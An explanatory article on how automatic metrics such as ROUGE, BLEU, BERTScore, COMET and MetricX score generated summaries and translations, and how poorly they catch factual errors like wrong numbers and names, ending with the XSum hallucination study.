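# Automatic metrics and the detection of factual errors in generated text

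## How generated text is scored and what counts as a factual error

Natural language generation is the use of computers to write ordinary text, such as translations, summaries of articles, and match reports based on tables of statistics. Developers need to know whether a new version of their program writes better than the last one. Paying people to read thousands of outputs is slow and expensive, so they mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score a text.

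Suppose a local newspaper carries this invented item:

> Norrby's waterworks found bacteria in one of its wells on Tuesday. The city has told the 340 households on that well to boil tap water before drinking it, and expects to lift the order on Friday.

A summarization program condenses it to one sentence:

> The city told 430 households in Sundby to boil their tap water until Friday.

The sentence is grammatical and reads well, but the town and the number are wrong. A Norrby resident who relied on it would keep drinking the water, whereas a clumsy phrase would have slowed them down by a second or two.

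The newspaper item is the *source*, the input that the text should convey. In translation the source is a sentence in another language, and for a sports report it may be a table. A *reference* is a text that a person wrote for the same input. In this example it might be "The city told 340 households in Norrby to boil their tap water until Friday." Most of the common metrics compare the generated text with the reference and do not use the source.

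### Counting shared words

Surface-similarity metrics count the words, word sequences or characters that a text shares with a reference. Their usual unit is the *n-gram*, a run of *n* consecutive words. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the standard metric for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004). If $x$ is the reference, $\hat{x}$ the generated text, and $S^n_x$ and $S^n_{\hat{x}}$ the lists of their n-grams, then

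$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{number of n-grams in } S^n_x \text{ that also occur in } S^n_{\hat{x}}}{|S^n_x|}$$

This is n-gram *recall*, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the generated text. Dividing the matches by the number of n-grams in the generated text gives n-gram *precision*, $p_n$. Papers often report the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

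BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002 for machine translation, starts from precision:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the generated text and $r$ that of the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can count as a match only once, so repeating a correct word does not add matches. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing. The factor $BP$ is the *brevity penalty*, which multiplies the score by 0.37 when the output is half as long as the reference. Without it, a program could reach high precision by writing only a few words that were likely to match.

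The Norrby sentence shares 12 of its 14 words with the reference. A correct summary could be worded differently: "Until Friday, 340 Norrby homes must boil water before drinking it, officials said." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the ROUGE recall scores for both sentences are as follows.

| | Wrong town and number | Correct, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
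| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0 |

The correct summary gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, though some software smooths the zero into a small positive number. The other sentence loses some of its score for its two wrong words, but far less than the correct summary loses for its different wording.

### Comparing vectors

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to repair this intolerance of paraphrase. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", they point out, BLEU is higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric replaces exact matching with the vectors that BERT, a neural language model, assigns to the words (strictly, to pieces of words). A vector is a list of numbers, and BERT computes it from the word together with its surroundings, so the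 same word gets different vectors in different sentences. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Call it $s_{ij}$ for word $i$ of the reference and word $j$ of the generated text. If the reference has $k$ words and the generated text has $l$, then

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

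Recall is the average similarity between each word of the reference and the most similar word in the generated text. Precision is the same average, but computed by matching each word of the generated text to the most similar word in the reference.

The averaging hides small errors. If the twelve unchanged words of the Norrby sentence matched perfectly and the two wrong ones only at 0.5, both averages would still be 0.93. The real similarity is probably higher than 0.5, since "430" is also a number and has the same neighbouring words as "340". Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more, which should include names and numbers. In their translation tests, it raised agreement with human ratings for some languages and lowered it for others. The weighting also doesn't change the similarity between two numbers.

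A *learned metric* such as COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict the rating a person would give. COMET takes the source text as input along with the reference translation, but researchers have found it weak at detecting changed numbers and names.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

A text is *faithful* if the source supports everything in it. It is *factual* if what it says is true, whatever the source says. The two usually coincide, but not always. Suppose an article states by mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A summary that repeats this is faithful but not factual, while one that corrects it to "Canberra" is factual but not faithful.

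Whether consistency with a source or factual accuracy matters depends on the task. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, count background knowledge that a model adds to a summary as an error even when it is correct and relevant, though they call it one of the most benign kinds. Someone summarizing a contract would also count such additions as errors, but someone asking a chatbot for a biography has no source in hand and wants the facts to be right.

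Content that the source does not support is a *hallucination*. Maynez and colleagues, who studied invented details in one-sentence news summaries, divided hallucinations into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misstates something in the source, while an *extrinsic* hallucination adds something the source does not contain. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) gives an example of each. Changing "former London mayoral candidate" to "former London mayor" is intrinsic, and giving the same person the title "President" is extrinsic. Both errors in the Norrby sentence are intrinsic. If the program had written that the bacteria came from a farm upstream, that claim would be extrinsic, though it might be true.

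Reference summaries can also contain information that the source text doesn't support. XL-Sum is a collection of a million BBC articles, each with a short summary written by the article's own author. Gilhuly and Shahzad report that its creators checked a sample of the English summaries by hand and found that 37.37% contained information a reader could not infer from the article. Journalists know things they leave out of the article body. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference also rewards a program for inventing the same unsupported detail.

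### Testing the metric itself

Researchers call the testing of a metric *meta-evaluation*. The commonest method is to collect human ratings and compute how closely the metric's scores follow them. For scores $m_i$ and ratings $h_i$ with means $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{h}$, Pearson's correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar{m})(h_i-\bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar{m})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar{h})^2}}$$

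Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Kendall's $\tau$ uses only the order of the items in each list. Ignoring ties, it is the number of pairs that the two lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

The result depends heavily on what $i$ stands for. At the *system level*, each item is a whole program, with its score and rating averaged over all the texts it generated. At the level of single texts, which translation researchers call the *segment level*, each item is one output. BLEU does well at the system level in translation. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 or more for BLEU in twelve of fourteen translation directions on the 2018 data from WMT, an annual translation competition. The two exceptions both involve Turkish.

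A metric's correlation with ratings of general quality is weak evidence of how well it detects errors. To measure detection, researchers use the metric to flag every text that scores below some threshold, then compare the flags with the errors that human annotators marked. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that contain an error, and *recall* is the share of erroneous texts that the metric flags. (Both terms here count texts rather than n-grams.) If 10 of 100 summaries contain an error and a detector flags 20 summaries, including 8 of those 10, its precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%.

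Plain accuracy misleads when errors are rare. A detector that never flags anything would be right about 90 of these 100 summaries. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the success rate on erroneous texts with the success rate on correct ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{errors flagged}}{\text{all erroneous texts}} + \frac{\text{correct texts passed}}{\text{all correct texts}}\right)$$

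The detector that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. The one that flags 20 summaries scores 83%, since it also passes 78 of the 90 correct ones.

Testing a metric with *injected errors* costs less than hiring annotators. The researcher takes a correct text, changes a number or swaps a name, and checks whether the score falls. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a study by Sai and colleagues that used 34 kinds of alteration and found that even high-scoring metrics were not entirely robust to simple changes. Injected errors rarely resemble the ones that summarization models actually make, so a metric may catch them and still miss the models' errors.

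### Why a fair ranking can hide a useless detector

A metric can rank systems in roughly the right order and still be no help in finding the error in one text, largely because averaging over many texts reduces the effect of chance variation. Suppose that differences in wording typically move a text's score by 15 points in either direction, and that a factual error lowers it by 5. The error's effect is then too small to detect from a single score. If one system makes an error in 20% of its texts and another in 60%, their average scores differ by 2 points. Over 1,000 texts each, the chance variation in that difference is only about 0.7 points, so the ranking comes out right.

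A score may also rank systems correctly without detecting factual errors. A weak system tends to write awkwardly and get facts wrong, so a score that reflects only awkwardness will still rank it last. Once every system writes fluently, such a score can no longer separate the accurate systems from the inaccurate ones.

Wording has a large effect on scores in real data. *References Matter* (2025) used *SummEval*, a set of 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each, and scored every human summary against the others for the same article. The highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for an article differed by about 35 points out of 100 on average. On single texts, reference-based metrics correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings. The correlation was even lower on a second set, where recent language models wrote all the summaries.

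Even the system rankings changed with the choice of reference summary. The experimenters ranked the systems repeatedly, each time drawing one human summary per article as the reference. Pairs of rankings agreed with an average $\tau$ of only 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and 0.38 for BLEU, compared with 0.79 for BERTScore. BLEU's good record in translation therefore does not carry over to summaries with a single reference, which is what most summarization datasets provide.

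### What the 2022 survey concluded, and what researchers still report

Gehrmann and colleagues reviewed about twenty years of such findings and titled their discussion "Similarity to References is a Red Herring". They argue that relying entirely on similarity is misleading because it rewards surface resemblance at the expense of meaning. In the studies they reviewed, BERT-based metrics, which compare vectors, were also sensitive to word overlap and could wrongly rate sentences with similar words but different meanings as similar. They doubt that metric scores can be trusted outside a few uses, such as ranking translation systems.

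The survey also argues that the usual standard of success, a high correlation with "quality", is not worth much when nobody has defined quality. It calls for metrics with a smaller and better-defined scope, and for human evaluation to continue alongside them. It found no consensus on how to break down or measure faithfulness, and judged even the best approaches of the time to be typically flawed.

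Some metrics are designed specifically to check whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, describe one group that uses the source to answer questions and checks the answers against the summary, and another that tests *entailment*, meaning whether the summary must be true if the source is. They add that even the best metrics struggle with subtle inconsistencies and may penalise accurate text.

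Most researchers still report the older scores. BLEU and ROUGE had effectively become standards by 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of the field. Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric. The survey in *References Matter* found that 79% of summarization papers at three such conferences in 2023 and 2024 used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. The older scores are also common in medicine, where a factual error such as a wrong dose matters more than poor wording. Of 113 studies in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU and 20 used BERTScore.

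In the largest count so far, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods of 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. ROUGE and BERTScore still dominate the automatic scoring of summaries. Translation has changed more. The share of papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when COMET reached 39.0%. They call the general pattern "metric inertia" and advise against using ROUGE or BERTScore as the main evidence of factual accuracy. They also checked 50 of the papers by hand to see whether the researchers stated what each metric was supposed to measure. Such a statement accompanied 11% of the mentions of ROUGE and none of the mentions of BERTScore.

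## Translation metrics and wrong numbers and names: the COMET and ACES tests

A Spanish sentence lists three musicians who influenced an album. The reference translation is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." Here are two other translations:

> Michael Jackson, Prince and Garza were, however, influences on the album.

> The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though.

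The first translation changes the name Madonna to Garza but otherwise matches the reference, while the second is correct. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the wrong translation shares 10 of its 11 words and 8 of its 10 pairs of adjacent words with the reference. The correct one shares only 6 of 11 words and 2 of 10 pairs, so a metric that counts overlap will score it lower.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 comparisons covering 146 language pairs and 68 types of problem. Each comparison has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and a worse one, and a metric passes if it scores the good translation higher. The dataset focuses on accuracy because modern translation programs produce fluent text, and because a wrong statement in a medical or legal text can be dangerous.

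### How ACES tests numbers, names, dates and units

The tests for numbers and names have three levels of difficulty. At level 1, the good translation is a paraphrase of the reference, and the wrong one is the same paraphrase with a name or number changed. At level 2, the good translation is still worded much like the reference, but the wrong one is the reference itself with a name or number changed. At level 3, the wrong translation is the same as at level 2, but the correct one is worded very differently from the reference, as in the example above.

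The Madonna sentence appears at all three levels, with the following overlap with the reference:

| | Correct: words | Correct: word pairs | Wrong: words | Wrong: word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Level 2 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Level 3 | 6 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |

Counting words gives the right answer at the first two levels but the wrong one at the third. Some alterations replace the whole name or number, while others add, remove or change a single letter or digit.

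Level 1 copies a test that the organisers of the WMT metrics competition ran in 2021, when most neural metrics handled changed numbers well. Amrhein and colleagues considered that test too simple. Two real translations of a sentence usually differ in many ways, and a useful metric must penalise a wrong number more than a difference in phrasing.

The date test changes the names of months. If the reference has "November", the good translation has "Nov." and the wrong one has "August". A metric that counts matching whole words scores the two translations equally, because neither word matches the reference. The unit test converts measurements. If the reference has "100 feet", the good translation has "30.5 metres" and the wrong one has "100 metres", which keeps the reference's number. In a second version of the test, the wrong translation has the converted number with the old unit, "30.5 feet".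 The designers expected the unit test to be too hard for the metrics of the time and included it to encourage work on the problem.

### Results for the metrics of 2022 and 2023

The published results use a variant of Kendall's $\tau$ in which a tie counts as a wrongly ranked pair. A metric that ranks half the pairs correctly gets 0, and one that ranks three quarters correctly gets 0.5. In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) ran the same tests on the next year's metrics. The table below converts their $\tau$ values for both years into the share of pairs ranked correctly. It covers a group of word-level errors that includes wrong numbers, names, dates and units, as well as nonsense words and some mistakes by real translation programs.

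| Metric | Method | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | shared words | 29% | 29% |
| chrF | shared character sequences | 43% | 43% |
| BERTScore | word vectors | 47% | 47% |
| COMET-20 | learned, with reference | 51% | – |
| COMET-22 | learned, with reference | 73% | 56% |
| COMETKiwi | learned, without reference | 75% | 73% |
| XCOMET, combined version | learned, with reference | – | 78% |
| MetricX, best version | learned, with reference | 86% | 88% |
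| MetricX, best version | learned, without reference | – | 83% |
| GEMBA-MQM | GPT-4 as judge, without reference | – | 65% |

BLEU did worse than chance, partly because of ties and partly because many of the wrong translations are near copies of the reference. BERTScore was not much better than chrF. The 2020 version of COMET performed at chance.

COMET-22's results differ greatly between the two years, although both papers describe it in the same words. The 2023 test probably used another version of the program, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the metric got worse. The GPT-4 judge's 65% may underestimate its ability. The judge derives its score from the errors it marks, so ties are likely, and the scoring rule counts every tie as a failure.

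MetricX did best in both years. It is a large multilingual language model fine-tuned on human ratings of translations. The best 2022 version was trained partly on MQM annotations, in which annotators mark each error in a translation and grade its severity. It ranked 86% of the pairs correctly, compared with 77% for a version of the same size trained without those annotations.

Metrics without a reference compare the translation with the source sentence. On average, their performance fell much less from level 1 to level 3 than that of metrics with a reference. The same difference appeared in another test, built from sentences that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. In one reference, a man speaks in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936, and the wrong translation swaps the two cities. In 2022, metrics with a reference, excluding BLEU and its relatives, ranked about 52% of these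 pairs correctly, compared with about 62% for metrics without one. The 2023 results were almost the same.

Amrhein and colleagues also corrected mistakes from real translation programs, using either the reference translation's own word or a synonym. For example, one program wrote that a dinosaur had "crumbs like the Velociraptor", which they corrected to "claws", the word in the reference, and to "talons". When the correction was a synonym, $\tau$ fell by 0.22 on average for metrics that use a reference and hardly changed for those that don't.

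The source has little influence on COMET's score, even though it is part of the metric's input and COMET could in principle check a name against it. One test uses a German sentence about a manager who fired a baker, where the word for the baker is feminine. The English reference has only "the baker", so only the source shows that "the female baker" is correct and "the male baker" is wrong. On a set of such tests, COMET-20 ranked 55% of the pairs correctly and COMET-22 ranked 67%. COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, reached 84%.

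### How choosing translations with COMET exposed the problem

The name and number tests in ACES build on Amrhein and Sennrich's *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022). Amrhein and Sennrich looked for COMET's weaknesses by using the metric to select translations and then examining those translations.

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to every possible translation. Most programs use *beam search*, which looks for the most probable translation while keeping only a few promising candidates at each step. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* looks instead for the translation that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model might have written. It works as follows:

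1. The model produces 100 translations of the same sentence, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A metric scores each of the 100 against the others, treating each of the others in turn as if it were the reference.
3. The program averages the scores for each translation and outputs the one with the highest average.

If $C$ is the set of samples, $x$ the source and $u$ the metric, the output is

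$$y^* = \underset{h_i \in C}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h_j \in C} u(x, h_i, h_j)$$

The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from choosing a translation that differs from the right one. Nobody knows the right translation in advance, so the method uses the samples in its place.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 samples have the correct year, 1970, and 10 have 1980. If the metric deducts an amount $d$ whenever the years differ, a sample with 1970 loses $0.1d$ on average and one with 1980 loses $0.9d$, a difference of $0.8d$. With a large $d$, a translation with 1980 will almost never score highest. If $d$ is only 0.05, the difference is 0.04, and slightly better wording can make up for it.

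This happened with a German sentence about a musician named Green who left a band in 1970. The sample that scored best on COMET gave the year as 1980, while the one that scored best on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, had the right year. In another sentence, the sample chosen with COMET misspelled the name of Algeria's President Tebboune as "Tebboene". In such cases, most of the samples contained the correct numbers and names.

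Amrhein and Sennrich then applied the method to about 2,000 news sentences, half from German into English and half in the other direction. A script flagged every number that appeared in the source but not in the translation, or the reverse. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms, such as "3 pm" translated as "15:00". After removing these by hand, they found the following rates of genuine errors:

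| Metric used to choose the translation | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, trained on overall ratings | 7.2% |
| COMET, trained on MQM annotations | 16.6% |

The COMET model trained on marked errors did much worse than the one trained on overall ratings. For MetricX, however, adding MQM annotations was associated with better results in ACES. Detailed annotations alone are evidently not enough to make a metric sensitive to numbers.

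The evidence is less one-sided for names. The script compared the names of people in each translation with those in the reference and computed an F1 score. From English into German, choosing translations with BLEU gave 62.5%, and choosing them with the better of the two COMET models gave 54.2%. From German into English, both gave about 65%.

Ordinary beam search got more numbers right than any of these methods. Random sampling produces more errors to choose from, so the rates in the table are a poor measure of how often a normal translation program gets a number wrong. The weakness matters more when developers use a metric to select outputs or to train a model. Training a translation model to maximize its COMET score does little to make its numbers accurate.

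### How much the score falls for a wrong number

To measure the sensitivity directly, Amrhein and Sennrich took human translations and altered one number, person's name or ordinary noun at a time. They added, removed or changed a single digit or letter, or replaced the whole number or word. They then scored the original and altered versions against the same 100 samples. The table gives the average drop in score. COMET uses a different scale from the other two, so only figures within a row are comparable.

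| Metric | Altered number | Altered name | Altered noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| BLEU (0–100) | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.05 |
| chrF++ (0–100) | 1.32 | 2.31 | 1.41 |

Altering a number lowered the COMET score about a sixth as much as altering a noun, but lowered the BLEU score 60% more. chrF++ also fell more for altered names than for altered nouns, though slightly less for altered numbers, probably because numbers are short and changing one affects few character sequences. COMET, a neural metric, was clearly worse at penalizing these errors than the simpler metrics it was meant to replace.

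BLEU has this advantage, even though it doesn't treat numbers specially, because numbers and names usually have only one correct form. That form matches the reference translation, so altering it lowers the score. Many ordinary nouns have several good translations, so the one used is often missing from the reference, and altering it then leaves the score unchanged.

Part of the contrast under COMET could come from the type of alteration, since changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing a digit in a number produces another valid number. But the difference remains when the whole noun or number is replaced. In translations into English, replacing a number lowered the COMET score by 0.064, and replacing a noun lowered it by 0.320.

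Altering a number also lowers the score by little compared with ordinary variation in wording. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by an average of 0.111 in absolute terms, three times the average effect of an altered number. Changing one digit lowered the score by only 0.024 in translations into English and 0.011 in translations into German, so no one could reliably detect such an error from the score of a single translation.

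The 100 samples contain mistakes of their own, and COMET was not designed to compare a translation with them, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the experiment with two human references instead. The drops in score were all larger (0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns), but a wrong number still lowered the score only about a fifth as much as a wrong noun.

COMET did better in the WMT test of 2021, where it usually scored a correct translation above a copy with changed numbers, but that test was much easier. When two translations differ only in a number, even a 0.01 fall in the score for the wrong one ranks them correctly. Choosing among 100 differently worded translations requires the fall to be larger than the score differences that have other causes.

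### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers and names

One possible explanation is that COMET's training data contained too few wrong numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by adding about 61,000 artificial examples to the roughly 640,000 real ones. Each artificial example was a real translation with a number or name changed. To rate these examples, they subtracted 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 from the original's standardized human rating, and they trained a separate model with each deduction.

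The smallest deduction had little effect. With the largest, altering a number lowered the score by an average of 0.393, up from 0.037 and more than the 0.337 for a noun. Replacing one digit with another still lowered the score less than a comparable change to a noun. So did replacing a whole name, a change that the new training examples did not include. Adding more artificial examples did not help further.

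Using the retrained metric to choose among the 100 samples also improved the results, but only slightly. The F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3% to 92.7% in translations into English and from 89.1% to 90.2% in translations from English. Choosing with BLEU gave 93.9% and 91.4%.

Amrhein and Sennrich suspect the cause is XLM-R, the multilingual language model on which COMET is built. XLM-R may learn very similar vectors for different numbers, and for rare words such as names, before it is trained on any ratings. Later training on ratings would then have trouble separating these vectors. They cite another study, which found that such models are bad at filling in the missing number in sentences like "A bird usually has ___ legs." They did not examine the vectors. They also left open whether the human raters had overlooked wrong numbers, in which case COMET would have learned from the ratings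 to overlook them too.

Retraining made COMET about ten times as sensitive to altered numbers but changed its average system-level correlation with human ratings by only 0.006. Measuring that correlation, the usual way to test a metric, would therefore not have revealed the weakness or the improvement. The experiments covered only English and German and a single family of metrics, but the later ACES tests showed similar problems across many more languages and metrics.

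### Combining COMET with word overlap

If BLEU reacts to wrong numbers and COMET accepts paraphrases, a combination might do both. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, tried three ways of combining them:

- They took a weighted average of BLEU, chrF and COMET, with weights that best matched human ratings. COMET received 93% of the weight.
- They fed the BLEU and chrF scores into COMET's neural network as additional inputs, so that the network could learn when to use them.
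- They aligned each translation with its reference, using the smallest possible number of edits, and tagged every piece of a word as "OK" or "BAD" before passing it to COMET.

For comparison, they also trained COMET on additional examples with wrong numbers and names, much as Amrhein and Sennrich had done. They tested all the versions on the mistranslation part of ACES and on DEMETR. DEMETR contains about 31,000 translations into English, each paired with a copy that has exactly one deliberate mistake. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly and the correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) with human ratings of individual translations.

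| Version | DEMETR | ACES, mistranslation | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET alone | 93.7% | 59% | 0.321 |
| Weighted average | 95.1% | 61% | 0.317 |
| BLEU and chrF as inputs | 95.6% | 57% | 0.323 |
| Word tags | 96.2% | 59% | 0.334 |
| Additional training examples | 93.7% | 63% | 0.322 |

The word tags gave the best results on DEMETR and the best agreement with human ratings, but made no difference on ACES. In DEMETR, the mistake is the only difference between the two translations, so lower overlap with the reference is a reliable sign of the mistake. In many ACES pairs, as with Madonna and Garza, the wrong translation overlaps more with the reference, so information about overlap can't help. Both test sets include many kinds of error, so the figures do not show how much each method helped with numbers and names.

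Another metric, KG-BERTScore, looks up names in a multilingual database to check whether the source and the translation mention the same ones, then adds the result to a vector-based score. KG-BERTScore ranked 69% of the word-level errors in ACES correctly in 2022 and 73% in 2023, no better than COMETKiwi in either year.

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recommends the simpler approach of computing BLEU or chrF separately as a check for malformed output. On English-to-German translation, COMET gave empty lines an average score of 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real translation system. When the target language was Russian, it gave translations into Ukrainian 0.797, not far below the 0.853 for translations into Russian. A word-overlap score would expose either problem immediately, but a single wrong digit changes BLEU too little for this check to catch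 it.

### Metrics and language-model judges since 2025

Some developers of translation systems now prefer to have a general language model grade translations. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with other metrics for Cohere, a company that builds such systems. Using human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages, they measured how often each metric agreed with the raters on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equally good. GPT-5.4, grading fluency and accuracy separately, agreed in 51.0% of cases. XCOMET agreed in 44.9%, only slightly more often than a variant of BLEU, at 43.7%. The chance level is not 50%, because ties are a third possible answer.

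Kocmi and colleagues report that learned metrics such as XCOMET and MetricX also performed worse than language-model judges in the 2025 WMT competition. They attribute part of the problem to better translations. Human annotators found at least one major error in 15.8% of the segments that a strong system translated from the 2024 WMT test set. When errors are that rare, differences in XCOMET scores depend more on the metric's bias toward certain words than on actual mistakes. On the harder 2026 test set, the same system made major errors in 24.0% of segments.

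Cohere also used a language-model judge as the reward in training, and the judge's weaknesses affected the result. The translations improved in some respects, especially accuracy, but got worse in a few languages with little training data, where the judge was weak. A further round of training fixed this. Amrhein and Sennrich had warned of this risk for COMET, and a judge that overlooked wrong numbers would presumably cause similar problems. The comparison with human ratings measured general quality, so it cannot rule this out.

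*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) is a small test of how well older language models detect the specific errors in ACES. Most of its 400 translation examples come from ACES, and they cover translation between English and either French or German, in both directions. The errors include changed names, numbers, dates and units. Each model was given the source and two translations, without a reference, and had to pick the one with the error.

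Guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5. With English prompts, Mixtral-8x7B, one of the two best models, averaged between 0.79 and 0.82, depending on the direction. A much smaller model that only tests entailment scored between 0.73 and 0.88. The larger Mixtral-8x22B did worse than Mixtral-8x7B and often gave unusable answers, such as that both translations were wrong or that neither was.

Error rates varied between the types of mistake, but Gogoulou and colleagues found no clear pattern. With only about ten examples of each type per direction, a moderate weakness in handling numbers or names would have been hard to see. The models were also far less capable than the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current judge could do.

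Two studies from 2026 found gaps in current metrics. One of them, *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), tested metrics on pairs of translations that differ in one deliberate error, using types of error chosen with the help of scholars. Neural metrics did much better than those based on word overlap, but they were least reliable on fine distinctions of meaning, which matter most to scholars of the texts.

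The other, *REBEAL* (2026), tested metrics on swapped names, and none detected them. The researchers also tried to identify name errors with simple rules, after human annotators had marked where each error was. The rules relied on signs such as a capitalized source word that was missing from the translation. They identified all 21 name errors in translations from English into Russian, but none of the 55 in another set. A wrong name usually fits its sentence as well as the right one, and *REBEAL* concludes that finding it requires checking the translation against the source.

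## Invented details in one-sentence news summaries: the XSum study

A reference summary of a news article often contains information that is not in the article, while a reference translation normally contains the same information as its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles word by word. The annotators found unsupported content in roughly three quarters of both the program-written and the journalist-written summaries.

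### The XSum dataset

The articles come from XSum, a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018) and built from 226,711 BBC web pages published between 2010 and 2017. Each page opens with a sentence that sums up the story, usually written by the article's author. XSum uses this sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23.

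Narayan and colleagues wanted a task that a program could not solve by copying sentences. In XSum, 36% of the words and 83% of the pairs of adjacent words in the reference summaries do not appear in the article. In a comparable set of CNN articles, the figures are 17% and 54%.

Removing the opening sentence also removes facts that the journalist had no reason to repeat. Without its opening sentence, one article begins with "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP" and gives his name only later. The input to a program that has to write the missing sentence may therefore lack the full name, the job title or the year.

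### How the annotators marked errors

Maynez and colleagues compared the references with summaries from four systems, all trained on XSum:

- PTGen, a recurrent neural network that can copy words from the article.
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also uses the article's topics.
- Trans2S, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) that learned only from XSum.
- BERTS2S, a similar Transformer that started from the weights of BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of other text.

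The researchers drew 500 articles at random, each with five summaries including the reference, for a total of 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article, marked every stretch of words that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences did not count as errors, and the annotators had to ignore the quality of the writing.

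One of the articles reported that the Conservatives had chosen Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London, probably against Labour's Sadiq Khan. The table shows the beginning of each system's summary and the ROUGE-1 score (F1, out of 100) of the whole sentence.

| System | Start of the summary | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| PTGen | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" | 45.7 |
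| TConvS2S | "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to stand" | 50.0 |
| Trans2S | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate" | 35.3 |
| BERTS2S | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | 66.7 |

"Former London mayoral candidate" and "former London mayor" are both intrinsic hallucinations, because they combine ideas from the article in a way it does not support. "Nigel" is extrinsic, because the name is not in the article. The two phrases come from different systems and describe different men, though Gehrmann and colleagues retell the example as if one phrase had turned into the other.

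ROUGE ranks the accurate summary first here. However, PTGen's sentence gets the party, first name and election result wrong, yet scores only about 4 points lower than another summary whose main fault is the word "former".

### How much was unsupported, and how much of it was true

The study counts a summary as hallucinated only if there is at least one word that all three annotators marked. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of summaries with extrinsic hallucinations that were true.

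| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Extrinsic but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 7% |
| Trans2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 5% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 10% |
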